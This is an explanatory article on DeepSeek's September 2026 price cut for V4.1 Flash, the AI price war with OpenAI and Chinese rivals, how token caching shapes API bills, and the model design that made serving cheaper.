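# DeepSeek V4.1 Flash pricing and the China–US AI price war of September 2026

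## How AI models are priced, and the price cuts before September 2026

On 10 September 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model named V4.1 Flash and lowered the price that developers pay to use its small models. The cut came during a price war. Chinese AI companies had been undercutting one another since late May, and at the end of July OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, had cut the price of the cheapest model in its GPT-5.6 family by 80%. DeepSeek had cut its own prices sharply in April and May, then raised them steeply in August, less than four weeks before it lowered them again.

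### What a developer pays for

Most people use these models in a chat app. Businesses and programmers usually use an API, which lets their software send requests to a provider's model, and they pay by the token. A token is a small piece of text or image data that a model reads or writes. It can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark, as DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* explains, and the charge is the number of tokens times the price. A single token costs so little that providers quote prices per million tokens.

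API providers charge separately for uncached input, cached input and output. Uncached input is text the model must process from scratch. Cached input is text the provider has already processed and stored, so it can skip most of the work and charge less; developers call this a "cache hit". Output is everything the model generates, including the reasoning it writes before its answer, and is normally the most expensive of the three. In early September, outside Beijing's busy hours, DeepSeek's small model, V4 Flash, cost $0.22 per million tokens for uncached input, $0.007 for cached input and $0.66 for output. The discount for cached input was therefore about 97%. OpenAI's is 90%, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026).

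Caching matters most for agents, models that carry out a task over many steps, such as reading source code, editing a file and running the tests. Each step can require a new request, in which the agent's software resends the same instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier steps. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes this repetition and how to avoid processing the same text again. The provider can reuse its earlier work only where the beginning of the new request exactly matches the old one, so OpenAI's coding agent adds new material only at the end.

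Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files and needs 30 requests, each of which adds 2,000 tokens to the record, half of them written by the model. The record never exceeds 80,000 tokens, but the model processes about 1.47 million tokens of input over the whole job because it rereads the record with every request. Only 78,000 of those tokens are new. If the cache catches all the rest, the job costs a little under 5 cents at the V4 Flash rates above: 1 cent for cached input, 1.7 cents for uncached input and 2 cents for output. Without a cache, it would cost 34 cents. Cached tokens make up 95% of the input here but only about a fifth of the bill, so a headline that quotes only the cached price leaves out most of the cost.

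The key figure for a provider is gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. A price cut reduces this margin unless serving costs also fall.

### DeepSeek and the V4 models

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company founded by Liang Wenfeng. It became famous outside China in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model priced at a fraction of comparable OpenAI products, and The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75%* (2026) dates the price competition with American providers from that release. DeepSeek's largest outside investor is Tencent, the Chinese gaming and internet group, which put about 10 billion yuan into its first funding round (刘, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*, 2026). Tencent also sells its own models, so it competes with DeepSeek as well as funding it.

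DeepSeek releases its models with open weights, meaning that it publishes their parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) so that others can run the models. The V4 series appeared in preview on 24 April 2026. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and V4 Flash has 284 billion, and both carry the permissive MIT licence (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*). Any company may therefore become a host, which runs another developer's open-weight model and sells access to it. Doubleword, for example, listed the July version of V4 Flash at $0.09 for uncached input, $0.02 for cached input and $0.18 for output. Its prices for uncached input and output were well below DeepSeek's own early-September rates, but its price for cached input was nearly three times DeepSeek's off-peak rate.

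At launch, V4 Flash cost 1 yuan per million tokens of uncached input, 0.2 yuan for cached input and 2 yuan for output, according to Longport's *DeepSeek V4 Shockwave*. V4 Pro cost 12, 1 and 24 yuan respectively. In dollars, the uncached input and output rates were $0.14 and $0.28 for Flash and $1.74 and $3.48 for Pro. DeepSeek blamed Pro's high price on a shortage of high-end computing capacity. It expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived in quantity in the second half of the year, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026).

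The fall in price came much sooner. On 27 April, three days after the launch, DeepSeek cut cached input to a tenth of its price across all its models and took 75% off V4 Pro in a promotion due to end on 5 May. It extended the promotion and on 22 May announced that the discount would be permanent. Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026) compares V4 Pro's new price of 3 yuan ($0.44) for uncached input with about $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $0.95 for the Chinese rival Kimi.

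Much of the market was raising prices at the time. Zhang reports in *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* that Amazon, Microsoft and some large Chinese cloud companies had raised API prices by as much as 463% as computing costs grew. Analysts cited by Zhang thought DeepSeek could afford its cut because V4 needs only 27% of its predecessor's computation on very long inputs. They also thought DeepSeek wanted to attract and keep developers. DeepSeek did not disclose whether a better supply of Huawei chips had contributed to the cut.

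### The price war inside China

Other Chinese companies followed within weeks. The smartphone and car maker Xiaomi made its MiMo V2.5 model 99% cheaper in late May. By the middle of June, as Jiang (2026), in *AI for less*, reported:

- Tencent had cut its Hy-MT2-Pro model by nearly 70%.
- MiniMax, a Hong Kong-listed AI company, had halved the price of its new M3 series.
- Alibaba was offering half off its newest model, Qwen3.7-Max.
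- ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, had brought out a video generator, Seedance 2.0 Mini, at half the price of the standard version.

Xiaomi and Tencent simply cut their prices. Alibaba's discount was part of a midyear shopping festival, and ByteDance launched a smaller model at a lower price rather than discounting an existing one.

Analysts gave Jiang two main reasons for the rush to cut prices. The models had become hard to tell apart (Bank of America Securities wrote of "limited capability gaps across incumbents"), so price was one of the few things left to compete on. The cost of serving them was also falling, so companies could give up revenue to gain market share. It is less clear which company started the wave of cuts. At the end of June, Jiang (2026), in *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*, named DeepSeek's May cut as the trigger. Two weeks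 earlier, Jiang had linked the wave to Xiaomi's cut, which came at about the same time as DeepSeek's and was larger in percentage terms.

### OpenAI's cut of 30 July

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July in three sizes. Sol, the flagship, cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, the mid-range Terra cost $2.50 and $15, and the small Luna cost $1 and $6. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced that Luna's prices would fall by 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20, and Terra's by 20%, to $2 and $12. Sol's price did not change. The cuts came quickly, since price cuts often come months after a launch, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed out.

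OpenAI attributed the price cuts to efficiency gains. Its engineers had used Sol to rewrite the low-level programs that run the models on their chips, which helped cut the cost of serving them by 20%. Sol had also run hundreds of experiments on a technique in which a small draft model proposes several tokens at once and the large model checks them together. Those experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If the two gains multiply, they lower the cost of a token by about 30%, which is enough to cover Terra's price cut but far too little to cover Luna's.

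Something else must account for the rest. OpenAI reported that distributing requests better among its machines had "dramatically reduced" its costs, without giving a figure, and this may have helped Luna more than the other models. OpenAI may also have launched Luna with a wide profit margin and then chosen to give it up. Its announcement named no Chinese competitor, but Axios described pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models as part of the background, and *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war* (Moyo, 2026) placed the cut in an industry-wide contest over price. The pattern of cuts fits that reading, since OpenAI cut most on Luna, the model closest in price to V4 Flash, and left Sol's price unchanged.

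### DeepSeek's price rise in August

DeepSeek, meanwhile, told customers by email on 29 June that V4 prices would double at peak hours, from 9am to noon and from 2pm to 6pm in Beijing, to spread out demand and keep the service stable. The surcharge was still pending on 5 August, when Zieminski (2026) checked DeepSeek's documentation for *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*, although some write-ups had reported that it took effect in mid-July. On that date, V4 Flash cost $0.0028 for cached input, $0.14 for uncached input and $0.28 for output at all hours.

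On 31 July DeepSeek released a retrained V4 Flash, which was the same size but much better at agent work, and it drew many customers. The model handled 7.22 trillion tokens in the week to 2 August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, according to The Standard's *Deepseeks API to see significant price hike in near future*. DeepSeek warned of a substantial price rise on 6 August and published the new rates on 13 August. They took effect at midnight Beijing time on 17 August.

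*DeepSeek raises API pricing for its V4 models* (Chen and Woo, 2026) reported that the new prices were 50% to 1,100% above the old ones, depending on the model, the type of token and the hour. The 1,100% increase applied to cached input on V4 Pro at peak hours, where the old price had been very low. For V4 Flash at peak, cached input rose fivefold to $0.014, uncached input roughly threefold to $0.44, and output nearly fivefold to $1.32. Off-peak rates were half as high, but still at least 50% above the old prices.

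DeepSeek's stated aim was "to allocate resources more reasonably", which is what a company short of chips would want and is consistent with what it had reported about its capacity in April. *DeepSeek不再白菜价* (刘, 2026) reports that one developer complained that V4 Pro now cost as much as comparable models, while others hoped that new Huawei chips would bring the price down again. The effect on customers depended on their time zone. DeepSeek's price list for early September confined peak hours to weekdays, so they covered 35 of the week's 168 hours. In New York, peak hours run from 9pm to midnight and from 2am to 6am, so an American firm working ordinary office hours paid the off-peak rate.

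DeepSeek's new off-peak rates on 10 September were all lower than in the first week of the month, but none was lower than in July, before the August rise. Cached input cost 0.02 yuan and uncached input 1 yuan, the same as V4 Flash in July, while output cost 4 yuan, twice the July price.

### Prices in early September

The table shows list prices in dollars per million tokens, with DeepSeek's rates just before and after the August price increase. OpenAI's cached rates are its input prices minus its 90% discount.

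| Model and period | Cached input | Uncached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, until 16 August | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| V4 Flash, early September, off-peak | $0.007 | $0.22 | $0.66 |
| V4 Flash, early September, peak | $0.014 | $0.44 | $1.32 |
| V4 Pro, until 16 August | $0.0036 | $0.435 | $0.87 |
| V4 Pro, early September, off-peak | $0.022 | $0.66 | $1.98 |
| V4 Pro, early September, peak | $0.044 | $1.32 | $3.96 |
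| GPT-5.6 Luna, at launch on 9 July | $0.10 | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, from 30 July | $0.02 | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, from 30 July | $0.20 | $2.00 | $12.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.50 | $5.00 | $30.00 |

The price gap was still very large among top models but had nearly closed among small ones. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) reports that Fable 5, a leading model from the American company Anthropic, cost $50 per million output tokens in August. Among small models, Luna's output cost more than twenty times as much as V4 Flash's in early July. By early September, Luna was cheaper than V4 Flash for both uncached input and output during the Beijing working day.

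The 30-request job described earlier would have cost about 2 cents on V4 Flash in July. In early September it would have cost just under 5 cents off-peak and just over 9 cents at peak, compared with roughly 8 cents on Luna, if both models used the same number of tokens.

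## What DeepSeek charged for V4.1 Flash

DeepSeek ran a two-day test of V4.1 Flash before the formal release on 10 September, 刘 reported. On 9 September, during the test, it announced new prices for its Flash models, effective from noon Beijing time (04:00 UTC) the next day, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek官宣调整flash系列模型定价* (2026). Customers had little more than a day's notice of the cut, compared with more than three days for the August rise.

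### The price list of 10 September

V4.1 Flash replaced two equally priced models, V4 Flash and an experimental version of it that could read images. DeepSeek kept the old model names working for the time being and sent their requests to V4.1 Flash, so users got the new model and its lower prices without changing their software.

The table gives the prices per million tokens. The last column compares the new dollar rates with those of early September, and the percentages are the same at peak and off-peak hours.

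| Type of token | Old off-peak | New off-peak | New peak | New off-peak, in yuan | Cut in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.007 | $0.003 | $0.006 | 0.02 | 57% |
| Uncached input | $0.22 | $0.15 | $0.30 | 1 | 32% |
| Output | $0.66 | $0.60 | $1.20 | 4 | 9% |

Reports of the size of the cut differed because they referred to different prices on this list. 刘 gave 60%, which is the fall in the yuan price of cached input, from 0.05 to 0.02. The cut in dollars is slightly smaller because DeepSeek rounds its dollar prices. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the cut at up to 32%, which matches the fall in the price of uncached input. Output became only 9% cheaper, so a customer who mainly used the model to write long texts from short instructions saved little.

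DeepSeek (2026) attributed the lower prices to a new model design that let it serve more users at lower cost. The design also needs less memory to store processed text, which may be why the price of cached input was cut the most.

DeepSeek kept the peak hours it had introduced in August, 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays. China's afternoon peak ran from 8am to noon in Berlin in September, so a German company paid double for most of its morning and the lower rate for the rest of the day. A service with steady traffic around the clock pays about 21% more than the off-peak price, averaged over the week.

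### What "under one cent" means for a bill

Cached input on V4.1 Flash costs 0.3 cents per million tokens off-peak and 0.6 cents at peak. Off-peak, uncached input costs 15 cents and output costs 60 cents, 200 times as much as cached input. The price given in press reports, "under one cent per million tokens", applies only to cached input. Cached input on V4 Flash had cost less than one cent since late April, except at peak hours between the August rise and the September cut.

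A customer's bill combines all three rates:

**bill = cached tokens × cached rate + uncached tokens × uncached rate + output tokens × output rate**

Take a coding agent that works through a long task. Over many requests it reads 10 million tokens of input, of which 95% come from the cache, and it writes 100,000 tokens of output. At off-peak rates the task costs:

- 9.5 million cached tokens at $0.003 per million: $0.0285
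- 0.5 million uncached tokens at $0.15 per million: $0.075
- 0.1 million output tokens at $0.60 per million: $0.06

The total is $0.1635, or about 1.6 cents per million tokens, which is more than five times the rate in the headlines. At peak hours the total is $0.327. Cached input accounts for 17% of the cost, uncached input for 46% and output for 37%.

The same job would have cost about 24 cents off-peak at early September prices, so the cut made it a third cheaper. At DeepSeek's rates before the August rise, it would have cost about 12.5 cents, so the September cut reversed only part of the rise for this job.

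A job can average less than one cent per million tokens only under unusual conditions. Even with no output, more than 95.2% of the input would have to come from the cache off-peak, and more than 98.6% at peak. Any output raises both thresholds. If 99% of the input in the agent example came from the cache, the average cost would still be 1.04 cents per million tokens.

Many companies do not keep the records this calculation requires. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts...*, cites a July survey by the technology news site VentureBeat of 170 businesses with more than 100 employees. Only 47% rigorously tracked what they spent on AI computing and what they got for it. A company that does not know how much of its input comes from the cache cannot tell which listed price affects its bill most.

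### The same job on rival models

Franzen also listed the prices of three leading models on the day of the release: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Sol's prices were already below the $5 and $30 that OpenAI had charged in July. The next table adds OpenAI's small model Luna and shows what the agent job would cost on each model. The last column gives the cost if none of the input came from the cache. Rates are in dollars per million tokens, and both job columns assume every model uses the same number of tokens.

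| Model | Cached input | Uncached input | Output | Job, 95% cached | Job, nothing cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.16 | $1.56 |
| V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.33 | $3.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.02 | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.41 | $2.12 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.30 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $5.85 | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.40 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $7.80 | $42.00 |
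| Claude Opus 5 | $0.50 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $9.75 | $52.50 |

With 95% of the input cached, Sol costs 48 times as much as V4.1 Flash off-peak, Opus 5 costs 60 times as much and Kimi K3 36 times. Without caching, the multiples fall to 27, 34 and 20. The gap widens with caching because DeepSeek takes 98% off the price of cached input, while the other companies take off 90%.

The gap in dollars, by contrast, grows as less of the input is cached. The agent job costs $7.64 less on V4.1 Flash than on Sol when most of the input is cached, and about $40 less when none of it is. A law firm that has a model read thousands of different contracts once each gets almost no benefit from caching, so it would save more per million tokens by choosing DeepSeek than a software company running agents would.

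Franzen illustrated the gap with an example in which nearly all the input is cached. An agent keeps 500,000 tokens of text in the cache and rereads them in 100 requests, for a total of 50 million cached tokens. These cost $0.15 on V4.1 Flash off-peak, $15 on Kimi K3, $20 on Sol and $25 on Opus 5. Franzen noted that the calculation leaves out output, new input and any fee for storing text in the cache. These omissions make DeepSeek's relative price advantage look larger. Reading the 500,000 tokens for the first time, at the uncached rate, adds $0.075, or half, to the V4.1 Flash bill, but only a tenth to the bill for each of the other three models.

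Which small model is cheaper depends on the time of day and the kind of work. V4.1 Flash is cheaper than Luna for the agent job at any time of day. Without caching, it is cheaper off-peak but almost 50% more expensive at peak. The September cut also made DeepSeek cheaper than Luna at peak for the 30-request job from the previous section, which had cost more on V4 Flash. On V4.1 Flash, that job cost just under 7 cents at peak and 3.4 cents off-peak, compared with roughly 8 cents on Luna.

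Franzen ranked models by the sum of their list prices for uncached input and output. V4.1 Flash was third cheapest off-peak, at $0.75, behind a version of Meta's Muse Spark called Contributor at $0.30 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 Flash at $0.40. At peak hours V4.1 Flash cost $1.50, the same as MiniMax-M3 and slightly more than Luna. The ranking gives input and output equal weight and leaves out cached input, so it suits short questions with long answers better than agents. List prices also don't reflect how many tokens each model needs to finish a task, which affects the task's total cost.

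### The plan to replace V4 Pro

DeepSeek also planned to stop serving V4 Pro, its larger and more expensive model. On 9 September it announced that it would send all V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash, at V4.1 Flash prices, until a future V4.1 Pro was ready. On 10 September it postponed the switch to noon Beijing time on 14 September, and on the evening of 11 September it dropped the plan. IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026) describes all three announcements.

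The switch therefore never took place, although news reports from 10 September still describe it as settled. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reports the switch in its headline, and The Next Web wrote that V4 Pro customers would now pay Flash rates. Those customers kept paying the unchanged V4 Pro rates, which off-peak were 0.15 yuan for cached input, 4.5 yuan for uncached input and 13.5 yuan for output.

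The switch would have saved those customers a lot of money. In dollars, V4.1 Flash cost 86% less than V4 Pro for cached input, 77% less for uncached input and 70% less for output. The agent job above costs about 74 cents on V4 Pro off-peak and 16 cents on V4.1 Flash. After DeepSeek dropped the plan, V4 Pro customers could still get the lower price by changing the model name in their software to "deepseek-flash".

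DeepSeek had argued that customers would also get a better model. In an email to API users, posted online by lionkor in *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)* (2026), it wrote that V4.1 Flash had "comprehensively surpassed V4 Pro across all key metrics" and asked customers to report any problems they found when comparing the two. A day later it kept V4 Pro "in response to user demand" (DeepSeek, *Change Log*, 2026), but did not say what users had objected to.

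One likely objection is that four days is a short time to retest a product that customers already use. Developers write instructions that work with a particular model, check that its answers arrive in the right format and learn where it makes mistakes. If the provider puts another model behind the same name, they have to repeat those tests. Even if the new model scores better on average, it may do worse on the task the product depends on.

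Customers who used V4 Pro to answer difficult questions without tools such as web search had a reason to keep it, even at more than four times the price of V4.1 Flash. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro scored 42.7% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, while V4.1 Flash scored 36.8%. V4.1 Flash led by 63.9% to 60.0% on the same exam with tools, and by 90.6% to 87.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line.

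V4 Flash users did not get the same choice, because DeepSeek retired their model on 10 September and did not bring it back. Other hosts still offered it. In late November, the July version was still available on OpenRouter at $0.06 per million input tokens and $0.18 per million output tokens, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026).

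### Prices since September

DeepSeek kept the September rates for V4.1 Flash when it replaced the model on 17 October with an updated version, V4.1-Flash-1017, under the same name. Its changelog, which runs to 13 November, lists no later change to the model's token prices, no retirement of V4 Pro and no release of V4.1 Pro.

The evidence that DeepSeek's prices were stable is weaker for the last week of November. On 26 November, overfeed.news, which tracks prices on OpenRouter, listed the October version at $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output, the same as DeepSeek's off-peak rates. Two days earlier it had listed $0.03 and $0.20. DeepSeek had announced no such change, and the listed price probably jumps because OpenRouter switches between the prices of different hosts. The match on 26 November is consistent with stable prices at DeepSeek but doesn't establish them on its own.

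A task could still become cheaper while the rates stayed the same. DeepSeek (2026) announced that the October version finished tasks faster and produced shorter outputs. Riley (2026) pointed out in *DeepSeek releases updated V4.1-Flash model it says completes tasks faster* that the company did not disclose how much shorter they were. In the agent job above, output costs 6 of the 16 cents, so a 10% reduction in output would lower the bill by just under 4%. The saving would be slightly larger in practice, because the agent would also reread less of its own text.

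Other charges could raise the bill. In October DeepSeek began offering developers its search engine and a service that fetches web pages, each at $0.75 per 1,000 calls. Calls from the coding tools DeepSeek Harness, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were free until the end of October. A hundred searches cost 7.5 cents, as much as all the uncached input in the agent job, and the results then added further input. In November DeepSeek added paid services for reading text in images and handling speech.

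DeepSeek also kept its prices unchanged after its API failed for nearly five hours on 15 October. Some experts blamed a shortage of computing capacity, Riley reported. DeepSeek apologised and gave users credits based on what they had spent the week before.

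## Why V4.1 Flash cost less to run

V4.1 Flash has almost twice as many parameters as V4 Flash, yet DeepSeek found it cheaper to serve. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *Pushing the Limits of KV Cache Compression* (2026), the model does about half the usual computation on new input and needs much less memory for earlier text. The memory saving is larger and matters most for cached input.

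### What happens when a request arrives

The provider first checks whether the request begins with text it has already processed. It then does up to three kinds of work, each with its own price:

- It loads the stored results for the text it has seen before. The cached input rate pays for this.
- It runs the rest of the input through the model, many tokens at a time, and stores the results. The uncached input rate pays for this.
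- It generates the answer one token at a time, using the stored results for everything that came before. The output rate pays for this.

These stored results are the KV cache. A language model is a stack of layers (V4.1 Flash has 40), and in each layer a step called attention lets a token draw on earlier ones. For every earlier token, attention needs a key, which determines how much that token matters, and a value, which carries its information. Later text doesn't change the keys and values of earlier text, so the provider can compute them once and keep them.

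While the model works on a request, the cache has to be in HBM, the fast, expensive memory beside the chip. Between requests, the provider can keep it on solid-state drives (SSDs), which are slower and much cheaper. A cached token therefore uses storage, bandwidth and some HBM, but hardly any computation.

Output is expensive because the model needs each token before it can generate the next, so the chip has to read the parameters from memory again at every step. Providers generate answers for many users at once so one read serves them all, but each user's cache takes up HBM, which limits how many users can share a chip. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports measurements by the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models. Running an earlier DeepSeek model, a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips handled 52,300 input tokens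 a second but only 22,300 output tokens, so each output token took 2.3 times as much hardware time as an input token. DeepSeek charges four times as much for output as for uncached input on V4.1 Flash, whose design makes uncached input even cheaper to process.

### Half the layers for new input

V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters. Like V4 Flash, it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. Every layer contains 384 small networks, called experts. The model picks six of them for each token and also uses one that all tokens share. The total number of parameters determines how much memory they need, and the number used on each token largely determines the computation.

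V4 Flash uses 13 billion active parameters for every token. V4.1 Flash uses 8 billion for each new input token, which is 38% fewer, and 16 billion for each output token, which is 23% more.

The difference between input and output comes from a design DeepSeek calls a causal encoder–decoder. In an ordinary model, each layer computes its keys and values from the results of the layer below, so every input token has to pass through every layer. DeepSeek divides V4.1 Flash's 40 layers into a lower half, the encoder, and an upper half, the decoder. Each decoder layer uses its own weights to compute its long-range keys and values directly from the encoder's final results. Most input tokens can therefore stop at layer 20, while output tokens still pass through all 40 layers. The idea builds on YOCO, a 2024 design in which the upper layers share a cache made by the lower ones.

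The end of the input is an exception. Besides its long-range attention, every layer has a local view of the latest 128 tokens, and the keys and values for that view come from the layer's own results. DeepSeek therefore runs the last 128 input tokens through the decoder as well. If one token passing through one layer counts as one pass, the work for N new tokens is:

**passes = 20 × N + 20 × 128, instead of 40 × N**

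An agent step with 2,000 new tokens takes 42,560 passes instead of 80,000, a reduction of 47%. The reduction approaches half for very long new inputs but is only 18% for 200 new tokens.

The shortcut at the end of the input makes the result somewhat less precise. Each layer's local view adds 128 earlier tokens to those the layer above needs, so an exact calculation would have to run up to 2,560 tokens through the decoder. In the 2,000-token step, this would bring the total to 91,200 passes, more than in an ordinary model. DeepSeek uses an approximation instead, and trained the model with the same shortcut so that it could adapt.

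### Sharing the cache between layers

The encoder–decoder design mainly saves computation. To save memory, DeepSeek made most layers share their long-range cache. Only four of the 40 layers write one:

- Three encoder layers each store one entry for every two tokens.
- One decoder layer stores one entry for every token.

That makes 2.5 entries per token. Another 34 layers read these entries, and the two lowest layers use only the local view. If each of the 38 layers with long-range attention kept its own entries at the same compression, there would be 29 per token, so sharing reduces the number by 91%.

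The layers also share much of the work of searching the cache. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026), a layer reads, for each new token, the latest 128 tokens and up to 512 entries that a lightweight search selects from the rest, rather than a million entries. Eight layers run that search, and the other 30 reuse the most recent result.

The first search in the decoder covers the whole text and lists at most 16,384 promising positions. The four later searches cover only the positions on that list. With a million tokens of text, the five searches together score about 1.07 million positions for each output token, instead of the 5 million they would score if each covered the whole text. DeepSeek calculates in its technical report that lengthening the text from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the computation per output token by only a quarter.

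Sharing search results makes the layers somewhat less flexible, because a layer that reuses another's result can't select a passage useful only to it. DeepSeek acknowledges that selection errors could make the model worse in situations the company hasn't tested.

### Storing the cache in four bits

V4.1 Flash also stores each number in the long-range cache in four bits, whereas V4 Flash used eight for most of them. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so each group of 16 numbers shares an eight-bit scale factor that adjusts them to the right range. Including the scale factor, each number takes 4.5 bits.

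These settings account exactly for the cache size that DeepSeek reports. An entry consists of 512 numbers that hold the content and 128 that serve the search:

- The content takes 256 bytes, plus 32 bytes for its scales.
- The search key takes 64 bytes, plus 4 bytes for its scales.

Each entry is 356 bytes, so at 2.5 entries per token, the total is 890 bytes per token. With eight-bit content, it would be at least 1,450 bytes, so the change saves roughly 40%.

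The chip must expand the four-bit content before using it, which adds a little work and doesn't speed up the attention calculation. Rounding also loses detail. DeepSeek rounded the numbers the same way during the later stages of training, so the model learned to work with rounded values. DeepSeek reports only "marginal performance degradation". It kept eight bits for the local cache of the latest 128 tokens, which was more sensitive to rounding.

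### Rebuilding the local cache on demand

That local cache is small, at roughly 3 MB per session, but V4 Flash stored it wastefully. For each exchange, DeepSeek saved one copy from the end of the user's message and another from the end of the answer, and kept both on SSDs for days. In conversations with many short turns, the copies piled up until they filled nearly half of DeepSeek's cache storage.

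Few of the cached copies were useful after the first few minutes. Users who continue a conversation usually do so soon, and their next turn makes the old copy obsolete. With V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek therefore keeps the local cache only briefly, in a tenth of each machine's ordinary memory. 卜 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架* that the cache lasts about 180 seconds in practice and is still there for more than 98% of the requests that need it.

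For the remaining requests, the system rebuilds it by running the last 128 tokens of the cached text through the model again. An exact reconstruction would need 128 tokens for each layer, or 5,120 for a 40-layer model. DeepSeek had found with V4 that this took too much computation.

The rebuilt version is only approximate because the 128 tokens no longer have access to the local text before them. The same request can therefore produce slightly different internal results depending on where the cached part ended. DeepSeek found that this "barely compromises response quality", but listed the points where a session resumes from the cache among the areas that needed more testing.

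### What the compression did to accuracy

DeepSeek describes the accuracy losses from these changes as negligible or marginal but gives no scores for them. A good test would compare two models that differ in only one feature, such as the shared cache, but the technical report contains no results from such a comparison.

It does compare V4.1 Flash with earlier models, as they stood before the final stages of training. On LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long texts, V4.1 Flash scored 45.2, V4 Flash 44.7 and V4 Pro 51.5. V4.1 Flash therefore gained half a point over V4 Flash on this test, compared with almost ten points on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The smaller gain is consistent with compression offsetting part of the benefit of a larger model on long texts. But the models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference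 is due to compression.

### How many sessions fit in memory

V4.1 Flash's long-range cache takes 890 bytes per token, so a session with a million tokens of text needs 0.89 GB of HBM for it. V4 Flash needed about four times as much, or 3.6 GB. Even so, V4 Flash's cache took only 7% of the memory that the older V3.2 needed at this length, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4: a million-token context that agents can actually use* (2026). DeepSeek's first model used 437 times as much per token as V4.1 Flash, or what would be 389 GB for a million tokens.

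V4.1 Flash uses an eighth as much SSD space for its cache as V4 Flash, because the shared four-bit cache is a quarter of the size and it no longer stores the local copies, which took up nearly half the space. The table shows what fits in a fixed amount of memory.

| | V4 Flash | V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| HBM for a million-token session | 3.6 GB | 0.89 GB |
| Million-token sessions in 100 GB of HBM | 28 | 112 |
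| 98,000-token sessions in 100 GB of HBM | about 290 | about 1,150 |
| SSD space for a million tokens | 7.1 GB | 0.89 GB |
| Million-token sessions on 1 TB of SSD | 140 | 1,120 |

The SSD figures for V4 Flash are averages over DeepSeek's traffic. A single long document with one question about it would have left few local copies, so the saving in that case would be closer to fourfold.

Cached input benefits most because nearly all of its cost depends on the size of the cache. A smaller cache takes up less SSD space, moves to the chip faster and leaves more HBM for other users. Uncached input benefits less because its cost depends mainly on computation, which fell less. Output benefits because the extra HBM lets more users share each reading of the parameters, but it also needs more active parameters than before.

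The September price cuts follow the same order, with the largest on cached input and the smallest on output. But costs alone don't explain the prices, because in July DeepSeek charged just as little for cached input on V4 Flash, whose cache was several times larger. The new design helped DeepSeek return to that price after the August rise.

Figures from December show how much computation caching avoids. DeepSeek measured two hours of traffic on Huawei's Ascend chips, in which requests averaged 98,440 input tokens and 97.2% of the input came from the cache, leaving about 2,760 new tokens per request. At full load, each card processed 26,030 new tokens a second, or 929,600 including cached ones, according to *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The larger number is the smaller one divided by the 2.8% of input that was new, so it reflects the computation avoided and doesn't measure how fast the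 card can load a cache.

### Savings on output

Generating output takes 23% more active parameters than it did on V4 Flash, so DeepSeek had to find savings elsewhere. One saving comes from a small draft model, a technique OpenAI also used for GPT-5.6. DeepSeek's version, DSpark, proposes five tokens at a time and estimates how likely each is to be right. It has the full model check fewer of them when the later ones look doubtful or the system is busy. 卜 reported that this raised throughput by 6% compared with always checking all five.

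DeepSeek also reduced the traffic between the chip and its memory. V4 and V4.1 pass four parallel streams of intermediate results from layer to layer. The V4 software read and wrote these streams in several steps. The V4.1 software combines those steps, which halves the traffic. To make this possible, each stage mixes the streams using weights calculated one stage earlier. DeepSeek again reports a negligible loss of accuracy but gives no figures.

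Besides its 552 billion other parameters, V4.1 Flash has 196 billion in lookup tables called Engram, which give the model more knowledge without much more computation. The model looks up entries using the latest two, three or four tokens, so the system can determine in advance which entries it will need and fetch them while the chip is doing other work. The tables can therefore stay in ordinary memory, where they take up about 196 GB.

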